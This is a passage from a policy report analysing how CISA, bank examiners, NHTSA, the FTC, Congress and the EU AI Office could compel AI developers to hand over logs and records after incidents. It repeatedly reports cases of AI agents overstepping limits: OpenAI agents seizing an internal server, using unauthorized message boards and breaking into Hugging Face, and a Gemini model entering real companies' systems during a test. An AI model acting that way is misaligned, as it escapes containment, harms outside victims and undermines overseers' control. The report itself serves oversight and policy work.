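earliest subpoena = 72 hours for the report + 72 hours after the request = 144 hours, or 6 days

CISA would achieve this only if it sent the request as soon as the report was overdue. The agency must have reason to believe the company had a covered incident and failed to report it, though a news story can be enough. Officials can ask questions informally before the report is due, but doing so probably wouldn't start the second 72 hours.

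Suppose a covered victim had realized at noon on July 13 that agents had broken into its systems, and had told nobody. CISA could not have issued a subpoena before noon on July 19. If the victim had three days to answer and a court then took 30 days to enforce the subpoena, the information would have arrived 39 days after the discovery.

CISA's director must issue the subpoena personally, because the law forbids delegating this power. A subpoena sent electronically is invalid without a digital signature or something equivalent. CISA can prepare for both requirements in advance.

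The proposed appeal could cause more delay. The company would have seven days after service to ask the director to withdraw the subpoena. The proposal sets no deadline for the director's decision and doesn't make clear whether the company has to answer in the meantime. A company that wanted more time could appeal on the seventh day, which is day 13 at the earliest. The final rule could prevent this by keeping the subpoena's original deadline in force during an appeal.

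For some developers, losing government business would be a bigger threat than a court case. If a company's failure to comply may justify suspending it from federal contracts, the proposed rule would require CISA's director to refer the case to the official who can order the suspension. Lying to CISA in a report or an answer could also lead to criminal charges.

CISA's director can subpoena information needed to establish whether a covered incident occurred, to fill in the missing report and to assess the effects on national security, the economy or public health. Logs would easily meet this test, and the proposed rule also mentions data and physical items. The director would struggle to show that a copy of the weights was necessary, though a hash of them might be if the company suspected a theft. CIRCIA also leaves the Stored Communications Act's restrictions in place, so CISA couldn't subpoena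 a customer's prompts from a provider covered by that Act.

CISA can't use this subpoena for every follow-up question. If a company files a report on time but with little detail, CISA could argue that the company hasn't reported in accordance with the law. But if the report contains everything the rule requires, CISA can only ask for more, and the company can refuse.

### Which AI developers the rule would cover

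A covered company must belong to one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, including information technology, which AI developers most obviously fit. It must also either exceed the federal small-business size limit for its industry or meet one of the proposed rule's sector criteria. The size limit is based on the number of employees or annual revenue, depending on the industry, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*.

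| Test in the proposed rule | Likely result for AI companies |
|---|---|
| Exceeds the small-business limit | Covers the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but leaves out many start-ups |
| Knowingly supplies information technology to the federal government | Covers a developer of any size that sells to a federal agency |
| Sells, licenses or maintains software with high privileges or direct access to computers or networks | Probably covers a product that lets an agent run commands on customers' machines; a simple chatbot is less certain |
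| Must report cyber incidents to the Defense Department under its standard contract clause | Covers defense contractors that use AI, and developers that hold protected defense information |

CISA could still change these tests. In February 2026 it reopened several questions, including the criteria for information technology (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). In 2024 it had raised the idea of covering cloud and managed-service providers that use open-source code in their own software. That could extend the rules to smaller cloud hosts that run AI models for other companies.

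CISA then held four online town halls in June. The Federal Register notice (2026) scheduled information technology for the last one, on June 18. Many speakers at the town halls wanted CISA to drop the size test. CISA didn't promise to, but Fein and colleagues report that officials repeatedly asked how to make the sector criteria more precise. An industry source told CyberScoop that CISA seemed likely to start with a narrower rule and perhaps build on it later.

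Dropping the size test might not matter much for the largest US developers, because those that sell to federal agencies would still be covered. A large developer without federal customers would then be covered only if it met CISA's software test, which doesn't specifically mention AI models. It is also unclear whether the rule will apply to foreign companies, such as Mistral or developers in China.

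### Three incidents tested against the definition

The proposal defines a cyber incident as an event that actually jeopardizes an information system, or the information on it, without lawful authority. A covered company has to report the incident if it causes any of these:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the company's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resiliency of its operations
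- a disruption of its business or services
- unauthorized access through a compromised cloud host, other service provider or supplier

A covered developer whose weights were stolen would probably have to report the theft as a substantial loss of confidentiality. The proposal doesn't define "substantial", but weights are among the most valuable things a developer owns. If the thief got in through the developer's cloud host, the report would be due under the last item on the list, which has no "substantial" test. A failed attempt wouldn't count if it never actually put the systems or information at risk. The report would describe what the thief took and how, but it wouldn't include the weights.

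**If a developer's agent breaks into another firm**, the victim has the duty to report, because the duty belongs to the company that "experiences" the incident. In the July case, Hugging Face would have had to report if the rule covered it. OpenAI would not have had to report the damage to Hugging Face, even if it had known from the start that its agents were responsible. If the victim is too small to be covered and meets no sector criterion, nobody has to report the break-in. Other companies whose systems the agents used along the way could have their own reporting duties.

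The developer may still have to report what the agent did inside the developer's own network. The proposed definition applies "regardless of cause", so CISA could argue that the server takeover OpenAI discovered on July 5 was a substantial loss of integrity, even if OpenAI's own model carried it out. If the rule had been in force, that reading might have made a report due on July 8, before the attack on Hugging Face began.

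OpenAI could reply that it had authorized the agents to run, or that one server wasn't a substantial loss. It might also rely on an exclusion for good-faith attacks carried out at the system owner's specific request, although nobody had asked the agents to take over that server. CISA could settle much of this by stating in the final rule whether an agent that exceeds its permissions acts "without lawful authority".

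**A model behaves harmfully without a breach.** A chatbot that helps somebody plan a poisoning doesn't jeopardize an information system, so CIRCIA wouldn't require a report, though some state laws for AI developers may. An agent that deletes a hospital's records using access its owner gave it is harder to classify. The deletion would disrupt the hospital's work, but the hospital might have given the agent lawful authority to change those records. Here too, any duty to report would fall on the hospital.

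### How the government may use the information

CIRCIA restricts how governments may use incident reports so that companies are less afraid to make them. Federal, state, local and tribal regulators can't take enforcement action against a company using information they obtained solely through its report to CISA. The ban doesn't cover a regulator that expressly lets companies meet the regulator's own reporting requirement by reporting to CISA. Reports may also inform new cybersecurity regulations.

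Federal agencies may still use a report for cybersecurity, to respond to specific threats of death or serious physical or economic harm, and to investigate crimes arising from the incident. The FBI could follow leads in a report, but prosecutors couldn't introduce the report itself as evidence and would have to obtain the underlying logs separately. A company can't shield its existing logs from a court by copying them into a report.

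The ban on regulatory use protects the company that reports an incident, but not the developer whose agent attacked it. If the victim's report names the developer, a federal agency could use that information for a cybersecurity purpose and send the developer a separate demand, but it couldn't use the report as evidence in a proceeding against the developer.

The treatment of a company's information depends on when the company provides it:

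| How CISA gets the information | Can a regulator use it against the company? |
|---|---|
| Required or voluntary report | Generally no, if the report is the only source |
| Answer to the first request for information | Generally no, on the same terms |
| Answer to a subpoena | Yes, if the director decides that the facts may justify enforcement and passes it on |

A company that has missed its deadline has good reason to answer the first request rather than wait for a subpoena. The director can give a subpoenaed answer to the US attorney general or a federal regulator for use in a prosecution or enforcement action. Under the proposed rule, that answer would also lose the other protections given to reports. The law names only federal recipients, so a state attorney general, such as Alabama's, would probably need a separate subpoena.

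### Industry's objections and CISA's reply

Companies object to how many businesses the proposed rule would cover, how many incidents they would have to report and how much detail they would have to provide. CISA estimated that it would cover about 316,000 entities, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). At the first town hall, speakers from health care, the car industry and other sectors complained about having to report the same attack to several agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Health, Auto Sectors Call for Limits on Cyber Reporting Rule* (2026).

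Under the proposed rule, an incident becomes reportable only if it causes real harm or unauthorized access, so companies wouldn't have to report every time a foreign entity "tickles our firewall", as a security chief at a Nebraska power utility feared. The objection that companies would have to file duplicate reports is stronger. CIRCIA lets a company report to another federal agency instead of CISA if the content and timing are similar and the agency has an agreement with CISA, but the proposal didn't identify any existing reporting duty that would qualify.

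Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, replied that the reports would support a national early-warning system and that CISA would send companies timely advice on keeping attackers out. CISA also noted that companies can send a brief first report and add details later. On duplication, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said in September that officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). None of these replies committed CISA to a particular change.

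Many companies also want to leave their security measures out of the report, because a collection of such descriptions would help attackers. CISA has said it is willing to hear more about narrowing the contents, but it can't remove this item completely because Congress required reports to describe the defenses in place, where applicable. Congress also required any identifying information about the attacker. CISA could ask for less detail on defenses in the first 72 hours and still get the network addresses and malware samples that other victims need.

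A narrower rule might help CISA find urgent reports sooner. At a November hearing, lawmakers heard that the agency had nearly 1,000 fewer employees than in January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). The White House says CISA has since added more than 200 people in critical roles and expects to hire over 400 more.

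## Examinations and special orders by US regulators

No US regulator has a standing power to examine AI developers as such. Bank examiners have that power over banks before anything goes wrong, so they can ask for a bank's logs on the first morning of an incident. CISA, by contrast, will have to wait at least six days before it can subpoena a company that hasn't reported a breach. A banking agency can sometimes reach an AI developer through a bank that uses its model, but otherwise an official needs an order addressed to the developer. The best guides to such an order are the crash-reporting order for automated vehicles and the demands that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent to OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026.

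### Why examiners get answers quickly

Federal law already lets examiners review all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, so a bank supervisor doesn't have to look for a legal basis after an incident. At the largest banks, some examiners work on the premises all year, so they already know whom to contact. Some people have proposed placing examiners on site at AI companies too. Open Banker estimates that about 600 of the roughly 10,000 federal bank examiners specialize in information technology, so an agency can send someone who can read logs.

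Banks rarely refuse examiners' requests, since the same agency can fine them, restrict their business and, in extreme cases, act against their charters. Their lawyers also have less reason to hold documents back, because giving privileged material to a federal banking agency doesn't waive the privilege against anyone else.

In the hypothetical case where a demand took 49 days, an agency with an examination power could have skipped the five days of legal research, the four days of drafting and the 30-day court dispute. The process would then have taken ten days, with three for the answer and seven for analysis.

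### Reaching a developer through its bank customers

Banks buy much of their computing from other companies. Under section 7(c) of the *Bank Service Company Act*, a banking agency may examine a covered service that an outside firm performs for a bank as if the bank were doing the work on its own premises. The agencies with this power are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, but not the regulator of credit unions.

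The Act covers sorting checks, calculating interest, preparing statements and any other "clerical, bookkeeping, accounting, statistical, or similar functions". It also covers services that the Federal Reserve had approved for bank holding companies by November 1999, which include processing financial data. The Act doesn't mention AI, so whether it applies to a model depends on what the bank uses the model for.

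| What the developer supplies or does | Can a banking agency examine it? |
|---|---|
| A model that scores payments for fraud or reconciles accounts | Very likely, as statistical or accounting work |
| An agent that answers customers' questions about their balances | Probably, as clerical work or financial data processing |
| A general chatbot that bank staff use to draft emails | Uncertain, since the bank may simply be buying software |
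| Internal research and pre-release tests | Probably not, since the developer doesn't perform them for a bank |

An examiner could therefore ask for the logs of the bank's own sessions, the model version that served them and the security controls around them. The examiner normally could not obtain records of the runs behind the Hugging Face attack. The argument for obtaining them would be better if the same infrastructure served both research and customers, because the controls that failed in research might also be protecting the bank's data. A request for a copy of the weights would be very hard to justify.

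Many banks use a model through a cloud host and have no contract with its developer. The Act applies when a bank has the service performed "by contract or otherwise". That wording might cover the developer as a subcontractor, but regulators' authority over the host is more certain.

The Act is weaker against a supplier than against a bank. It expressly applies the banking agencies' enforcement powers to service companies that banks own, but has no such provision for independent suppliers. If a developer turned examiners away, the agency would probably press the bank, which could threaten to end the contract. That threat might work on a small company that sells mainly to banks, but it would matter much less to a developer with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

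Banks must tell their regulator about a service contract within 30 days of signing it or of the work starting, whichever comes first. An agency can therefore, in principle, check its own files to see which banks depend on a particular developer.

Examiners have already used the Act on a cloud provider. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2019 that staff from the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond had visited an Amazon Web Services site in Virginia, where Amazon employees accompanied them, showed them certain documents on Amazon laptops and didn't let them take anything away. An agency couldn't analyze 70,000 agent messages under those conditions, so it should agree with suppliers before an incident on how examiners will receive and search large sets of logs.

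### The 36-hour notice

Since May 2022, a bank has had to notify its federal regulator of a serious computer-security incident as soon as possible, and no later than 36 hours after determining that one has occurred. The rule covers incidents that have materially disrupted or degraded the bank's operations, or are reasonably likely to, in a way that affects many customers, a major business line or financial stability. The bank can give notice by telephone or email.

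A supplier has a separate duty to warn its bank customers, but not the regulator, as soon as possible if an incident has disrupted, or is reasonably likely to disrupt, a covered service for four hours or more.

Suppose an agent damages the system that runs a bank's payment checks at 8 am on Monday. The developer warns the bank at 11 am, and at 3 pm the bank determines that the disruption is serious. The bank must notify its regulator by 3 am on Wednesday, 43 hours after the damage.

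This notice would not have helped in July, because the attack on Hugging Face didn't interrupt a banking service. A supplier whose agent quietly copied a bank's data might not have to give notice either, since the duty depends on disruption.

### Exchanges, power grids and transport accidents

Other US regulators work with shorter deadlines, but each covers only its own industry.

| Regime | Deadline | What starts it |
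|---|---|---|
| Securities exchanges | Immediate notice, then a written report within 24 hours | Responsible staff reasonably conclude that a covered system has failed or suffered an intrusion |
| Power grid | One hour for a cyber incident, end of the next day for certain attempts | The utility determines that the event is reportable |
| Transport accidents | No fixed deadline for records; investigators often leave within hours | The accident |

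The Securities and Exchange Commission can also examine the records of exchanges and broker-dealers at any time. If a broker's AI agent placed disastrous trades, examiners could ask the broker for whatever transcripts it had kept. The Commission has no equivalent of the Bank Service Company Act, so it would normally need a subpoena to get anything from the developer.

The one-hour limit for utilities starts only after the utility has worked out what happened, so a similar rule would not have helped OpenAI discover the Medicare breach any sooner.

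Staff of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) have the power that an AI investigator would most want, which is to enter an accident site and inspect any related record, process, control or facility during reasonable hours. The NTSB invites companies with technical knowledge to take part in the investigation, but they can't send lawyers to represent them. Nobody can use the NTSB's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which reduces the legal risk to companies when their engineers speak candidly.

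The NTSB has used these powers on an AI system. One of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona on March 18, 2018, and the Board published preliminary findings 67 days later. They included what the car's sensors had detected in the six seconds before the crash, and that Uber disabled emergency braking whenever the computer was driving. But the NTSB couldn't investigate an AI agent that broke into a website, because that isn't a transport accident.

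### Crash reports from automated vehicles

The closest existing precedent for AI incidents comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. Before 2021, manufacturers sent it regular reports every quarter. These covered a death only if somebody had made a claim or alleged a defect, and they didn't identify cars with automated systems. Meanwhile, companies were testing new driving software on public roads.

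Under 49 U.S.C. 30166(g)(1)(A), NHTSA can order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. It cited this existing power in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), which it served on 108 companies on June 29, 2021, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They included carmakers and robotics, AI, ride-hailing and software companies. A company's duty begins when NHTSA serves it with the order, and the agency can add companies later.

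The order distinguishes between automated driving systems, which are meant to do all the driving in at least some conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver supervises. A crash counts if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Companies must report the most serious crashes first, such as those in which somebody dies, goes to the hospital or is hit while walking or cycling.

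The original deadline for reporting crashes was one calendar day, with an update due on the tenth day (Hogan Lovells, *NHTSA issues Standing General Order requiring incident reporting for ADS and ADAS*, 2021). NHTSA later introduced a five-day deadline for less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023), then extended it to serious crashes in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

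| In force from | Most serious crashes | Less serious crashes |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | One day, with an update on day ten | Monthly, for automated driving systems |
| May 2023 | One day, with an update on day ten | Five days if an air bag deployed or a truck towed a vehicle away; otherwise monthly for automated driving systems |
| June 2025 | Five days | Five days for air bags, and for tow-aways involving automated driving systems; monthly for certain property damage involving those systems |

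NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) gives the agency's reasons for dropping the one-day report. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. These are good reasons for cars, because a crash is over by the time anybody reports it. An AI agent may still be running when an incident is reported, so the case for a one-day report is stronger, provided that the agency has someone reading reports on weekends.

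The order's definition of "notice" would be the most valuable part to copy. The reporting period starts when a company receives information about a crash from any source, including a news story or an internal test report, even if it hasn't verified the facts. Under CIRCIA, it starts only once the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred. If a similar order had required AI developers to report unauthorized control of their own servers within five days of such notice, OpenAI would have had to report its July 5 discovery by July 10, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began.

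#### What the reports cost and where they fail

NHTSA expects 9,574 reports a year from the 106 companies currently on its list. It estimates that each report takes two hours and that the total labor cost is about $2.4 million a year. NHTSA publishes the data every month, and companies can request confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the driving software, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. For AI, the version is one of the facts that other possible victims most need, so a similar order should not let developers withhold it without a strong reason.

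NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* lists many of the data's serious faults. Some companies have confused the two types of system. First reports can be incomplete or wrong, because companies must file them before checking the facts and don't have to seek out more information. A manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may learn of a crash almost at once, while another may not learn of one unless the owner calls. The first manufacturer can therefore look more dangerous because it reports more of its crashes. Companies also don't have to report how many cars they have on the road or how far those cars drive, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone.

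Reports from AI developers would be distorted in the same way. A developer that never searched its old runs would probably report fewer incidents than OpenAI, which has searched its own, and an official could easily mistake the lower count for a better safety record. A regulator sending an order to AI developers should ask each one how many agent runs it monitors and what share of its old runs it has searched.

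Late reports are another problem. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Claims Journal (2025) reported that Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA followed up on September 25 with a letter, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). NHTSA could tell the reports were late from the crash dates they gave, but it can't use this method to find crashes that a company never reports.

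The penalties are large enough to matter to a big company. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. At that rate, penalties for one late report would take more than 13 years to reach the maximum, but penalties for 100 late reports would reach it in 50 days. The agency can also ask the Justice Department to sue for the missing answers.

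The current order runs until April 2028. After reading 14 public comments, NHTSA decided in May 2026 to keep it unchanged and asked the Office of Management and Budget to approve the paperwork for another three years. An official who plans to rely on the order should check that the approval was granted.

NHTSA regulates only vehicles and their equipment, so it can't extend the order to AI developers in general. The order already covers companies that make AI for cars, including Nvidia. Another agency would have to write a similar order under its own statute to cover a chatbot or a coding agent.

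### The Federal Trade Commission's orders and demands

The FTC can send demands to most AI developers directly, because it enforces consumer protection and competition law across most of the economy. It has two main ways of getting information:

| | Section 6(b) order | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Study companies' business and practices | Investigate a possible violation of law |
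| What it can require | Written reports and answers, under oath if the FTC wishes | Documents, physical items, written answers and testimony |
| Usual time to answer | 45 days | About 30 days |
| If the company refuses | A daily penalty of a few hundred dollars, starting 30 days after a notice of default, or a court order | The FTC asks a federal court to enforce the demand |

Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act lets the FTC question companies without suspecting them of wrongdoing. In January 2024 the agency used it to question Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). FTC staff published their findings almost a year later.

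In September 2025 the FTC sent 6(b) orders about AI companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. It asked how they tested and monitored the chatbots for harm to children and teenagers, among other things, and gave them 45 days to respond. Orders like these could produce useful background about a developer's safeguards, but they would be far too slow for finding out whether an agent was still running.

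The FTC could choose a shorter deadline, because section 6(b) requires only a "reasonable period". It might also be able to copy NHTSA's order. Both statutes allow "general or special" orders, and section 6(b) also mentions annual reports, so its text seems to allow a standing duty to report AI incidents. But the daily penalty is tiny, and the FTC must use civil investigative demands when it investigates suspected unfair or deceptive practices. A developer could therefore argue that a standing incident order was really such an investigation.

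#### How a civil investigative demand works

The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand only under a resolution approved by the commissioners, and one commissioner has to sign the demand. In November 2023 the commissioners approved a general ten-year resolution for investigations of AI products and services. If it is still in force, staff don't need a new vote for each AI case.

The company must then talk to FTC staff about the demand within 14 days, which is usually when the two sides agree on search terms and partial extensions. If they can't agree, the company has 20 days from service, or until its answer is due if that is sooner, to ask the commissioners to limit or quash the demand. It doesn't have to answer the disputed items while the commissioners decide, which can take 40 days under the FTC's rules. A company could therefore withhold those items for 60 days before the FTC went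 to court. It still has to answer the undisputed questions on time, so the agency should keep urgent questions short and hard to object to.

Unlike the Bureau of Industry and Security, the FTC can send its own lawyers to court.

An FTC demand can clearly cover logs, test results and internal messages. Weights are electronic data too, but the FTC would have to explain why a consumer protection case needed them when a hash or a supervised test would do. The FTC also can't use a demand to get customers' prompts from a provider covered by the Stored Communications Act. It can share what it receives with other law enforcement agencies that agree to keep it confidential, but it generally can't show the material to outsiders without the company's consent, so a demand is a poor way to warn other victims.

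#### The 2026 investigation

On September 30, 2026, a senior FTC official confirmed a broad investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), the investigation concerns unfair or deceptive acts and potential harm to consumers. About two weeks later, the agency sent civil investigative demands to both companies. According to an Axios report cited in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, the demands ask for documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, and the FTC plans to send more to other organizations later.

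By then, about 12 weeks had passed since OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. If the FTC gave the companies the usual 30 days, their answers would have been due in mid-November. Answers that late are still useful for deciding whether a company misled people about its safeguards, which may be all the FTC wants to know.

The FTC's purpose also limits what it can ask for. It would have good grounds to request OpenAI's alert records if the company had made public promises about containing its models. Without such promises, the FTC would probably have to show that the conduct caused or was likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, and the direct victim in July was Hugging Face, another technology company. The FTC often treats small businesses as consumers, but Hugging Face would be harder to treat as one.

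### Requests from Congress

A member of Congress can write to a developer without first identifying a statute that authorizes the request or waiting for an agency's lawyers. On September 9, 2026, Senator Josh Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, sent OpenAI a six-page letter with 16 questions about the July attack. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that he wanted answers and documents by October 1, 22 days later.

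Hawley's questions went well beyond the outside review by METR and Redwood Research. MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that the review noted agents had been using unauthorized message boards since May but did not cover the earlier period. Hawley asked for every incident since OpenAI's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system. This request has the right scope, but it would be a poor first demand during an emergency because the company would have to search years of records before it could answer fully.

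OpenAI responded publicly by pointing to the investigation it had already carried out and the report it had published, according to AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen had written to the company separately, asking it to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to assess its models. An examination power would have entitled the agencies to that access without relying on OpenAI's voluntary cooperation.

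House members had asked OpenAI for internal incident logs by August 24. OpenAI provided only some of them, on August 31, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), whose publisher is suing the company over copyright. The House members received these logs about six weeks before the FTC sent its demands, although the article treats the late and partial response as evidence that OpenAI resists oversight. An agency that is preparing a compulsory request during an incident should also send an informal one.

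If the company doesn't answer a letter like Hawley's, a Senate committee or subcommittee can subpoena it under the committee's own rules, often with the agreement of the senior member of the minority party or after a vote. If the company defies the subpoena, the full Senate can vote to have its lawyers ask a federal court to enforce it. The Senate can also refer the matter to the Justice Department for prosecution, but the department may decline to bring charges.

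A Senate subcommittee used civil enforcement against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising site it was investigating over sex trafficking. It issued the subpoena on October 1, 2015, and the full Senate voted 96 to 0 in March 2016 to go to court. A judge ordered him to comply on August 5, about ten months after the subpoena.

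## European Union powers over general-purpose AI providers

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a regulator with standing powers over the companies that train AI models, under the AI Act of 2024. Part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, such as GPT or Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their products. The company that puts such a model on the EU market is its provider, and is usually also its developer. Providers have extra duties for models "with systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of these.

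The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office. Providers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine providers until August 2, 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Those powers began 12 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

These powers apply to the provider and its representative in the EU, but not to a customer who runs an agent. In the Epoch AI case, the Commission could have questioned Google but not Trajectory Labs.

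### From a conversation to an evaluation

| Step | What must come first | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Nothing, and the AI Office can skip it | None |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Nothing | The Commission sets it, with no minimum |
| Evaluation to check compliance (Article 92) | An Article 91 request that produced too little, and consultation of the AI Board | The Commission sets it |
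| Evaluation to investigate systemic risk (Article 92) | Consultation of the AI Board | The Commission sets it |
| Fine (Article 101) | Preliminary findings, and at least 21 days for the provider to respond | Five years from the conduct, or longer if the investigation interrupts the period |

The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. The Act doesn't say how long consulting it should take.

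Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request the documents that the Act requires a provider to draw up, "or any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The Commission can therefore request logs if they help show whether the provider has met a duty under the Act. An official who only wants to warn other victims still needs to link the request to one of those duties. The easiest way is through Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to reduce those risks, protect the model against attack, and document and report serious incidents.

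A request has to state its legal basis, purpose, contents and deadline, and mention the fines for wrong answers. One for an incident could read:

"This is a request for information under Article 91 of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 to assess your compliance with Article 55(1). State by 18:00 Brussels time on September 8 which model versions made the connections in Annex A, whether any are still running, and which other outside systems they reached. Send the matching network logs. Article 101 provides for fines if you supply incorrect, incomplete or misleading information."

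Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission examine the model itself, with access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It doesn't mention weights. The Commission can evaluate a model for compliance only if "the information gathered pursuant to Article 91 is insufficient", but this condition doesn't apply to evaluations that investigate systemic risk. A qualified alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts is a particular reason to start a systemic-risk evaluation, though the Commission can start one without an alert. In an emergency involving a systemic-risk model, an official should therefore rely on the systemic-risk ground and send an Article 91 request at the same time.

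In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) filled the gap on weights. It says that access may include the weights, the machines that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a test. Access can extend to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The provider must not impose technical limits that hinder a proper evaluation.

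A provider may be able to give access to weights without handing over a copy. The access has to suit the aims of the evaluation, so the provider could argue that supervised tests on its own machines are enough, and for most questions it would be right. Article 92's list is open-ended, so a provider would have a weaker case for arguing that implementing rules can't add weights to a power that doesn't mention them.

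The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging of what the evaluators do. This keeps the provider from seeing the evaluators' questions, as OpenAI probably could during the outside review of the Hugging Face attack. However, without those logs it would be harder to trace anyone who stole the model through the evaluators' access. Keeping a log that only a neutral third party could open would be safer than switching logging off entirely.

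Even this broad access is better suited to assessing a model's capabilities than to establishing its past actions. An evaluator on the host machines might find old transcripts, but an official who wants the records from a particular weekend should request them under Article 91.

### Deadlines and the right to be heard

The European Commission's implementing rules, which took effect on August 10, set no minimum time for answering a request, but they start time periods on the working day after the triggering event. If this applies to Article 91 deadlines, as it appears to, a provider that receives a request at 5 pm on a Friday with a one-day deadline has until the end of Monday, 79 hours later. The six-hour demand described earlier would then work only if the provider agreed to it. The Commission might try to avoid the rule by naming an exact date and hour, as in the sample above, but a provider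 could challenge a deadline that fell too soon.

A provider can request an extension before the deadline passes. The Commission then has to consider whether the reasons are good enough and whether the delay would harm the investigation. The Commission has a strong reason to refuse if an AI agent may still be running outside human control.

Under the rules on electronic delivery, the Commission treats a document as not received if it contains "viruses, malware or other threats". Agent transcripts and container snapshots from a cyberattack may contain such threats, so a cooperative developer could send evidence on time and learn later that it didn't count as received. The request should say how to package these files, for example in an encrypted archive that the Commission opens on an isolated machine.

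Another provision allows real-time or near real-time sharing through an API, with the Commission setting the method and duration. During an incident, this could give the AI Office a continuously updated list of newly found victims or blocked connections. The Commission would still need a legal basis for the request and staff to monitor the feed overnight.

The provider has a right to a hearing if the Commission wants to impose a fine, but not before it answers a request. The Commission must send preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can also see the Commission's file. These steps don't delay the collection of evidence, because the Commission can use its information powers before it opens proceedings.

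The urgent procedure is mainly a way to stop a model. The Commission can order interim measures before opening proceedings if it finds an apparent infringement and there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures are not limited to preventing the sale of a model, so the Commission might also try ordering a developer to preserve logs. That would be a new use of the rule, and the Commission would need some evidence of a breach, which it may not have on the first day of an incident.

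### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

The AI Act doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. This is the most serious legal obstacle to using it for an incident like July's. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach was an internal research model it had never released.

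The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes a test environment meant to contain it. Lawmakers presumably wrote the rule for planned trials, but an escaped agent that reaches the internet exposes outsiders to the same dangers with fewer precautions.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, says that the Act can be enforced from the testing phase if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. But four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, argue that the current rules leave Europeans unprotected during testing (*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, The New Indian Express). *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that some legal experts question how far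 the Commission's powers extend. By then the question also concerned Google, which had said on September 18 that a Gemini model got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test.

The Commission's reading serves the Act's purpose, but its critics' reading is closer to the plain wording of the exemption. The Commission may not need to win this argument to request information, because OpenAI also sells models in the EU and has to protect them against theft. If agents took over servers on a network that also holds the weights of a released model, questions about that network concern a product on the market. So do questions about any released model that took part in the attack. An official should build the request around those models and ask about the internal model as part of explaining what happened. A fine for the internal test itself would be much harder to defend.

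### The first requests, from August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on August 26.

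Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that developers of some of the most advanced models had received questions about safety and security. She didn't name them. Some developers got no request because they had been in close dialogue with the Commission for months. The questions covered:

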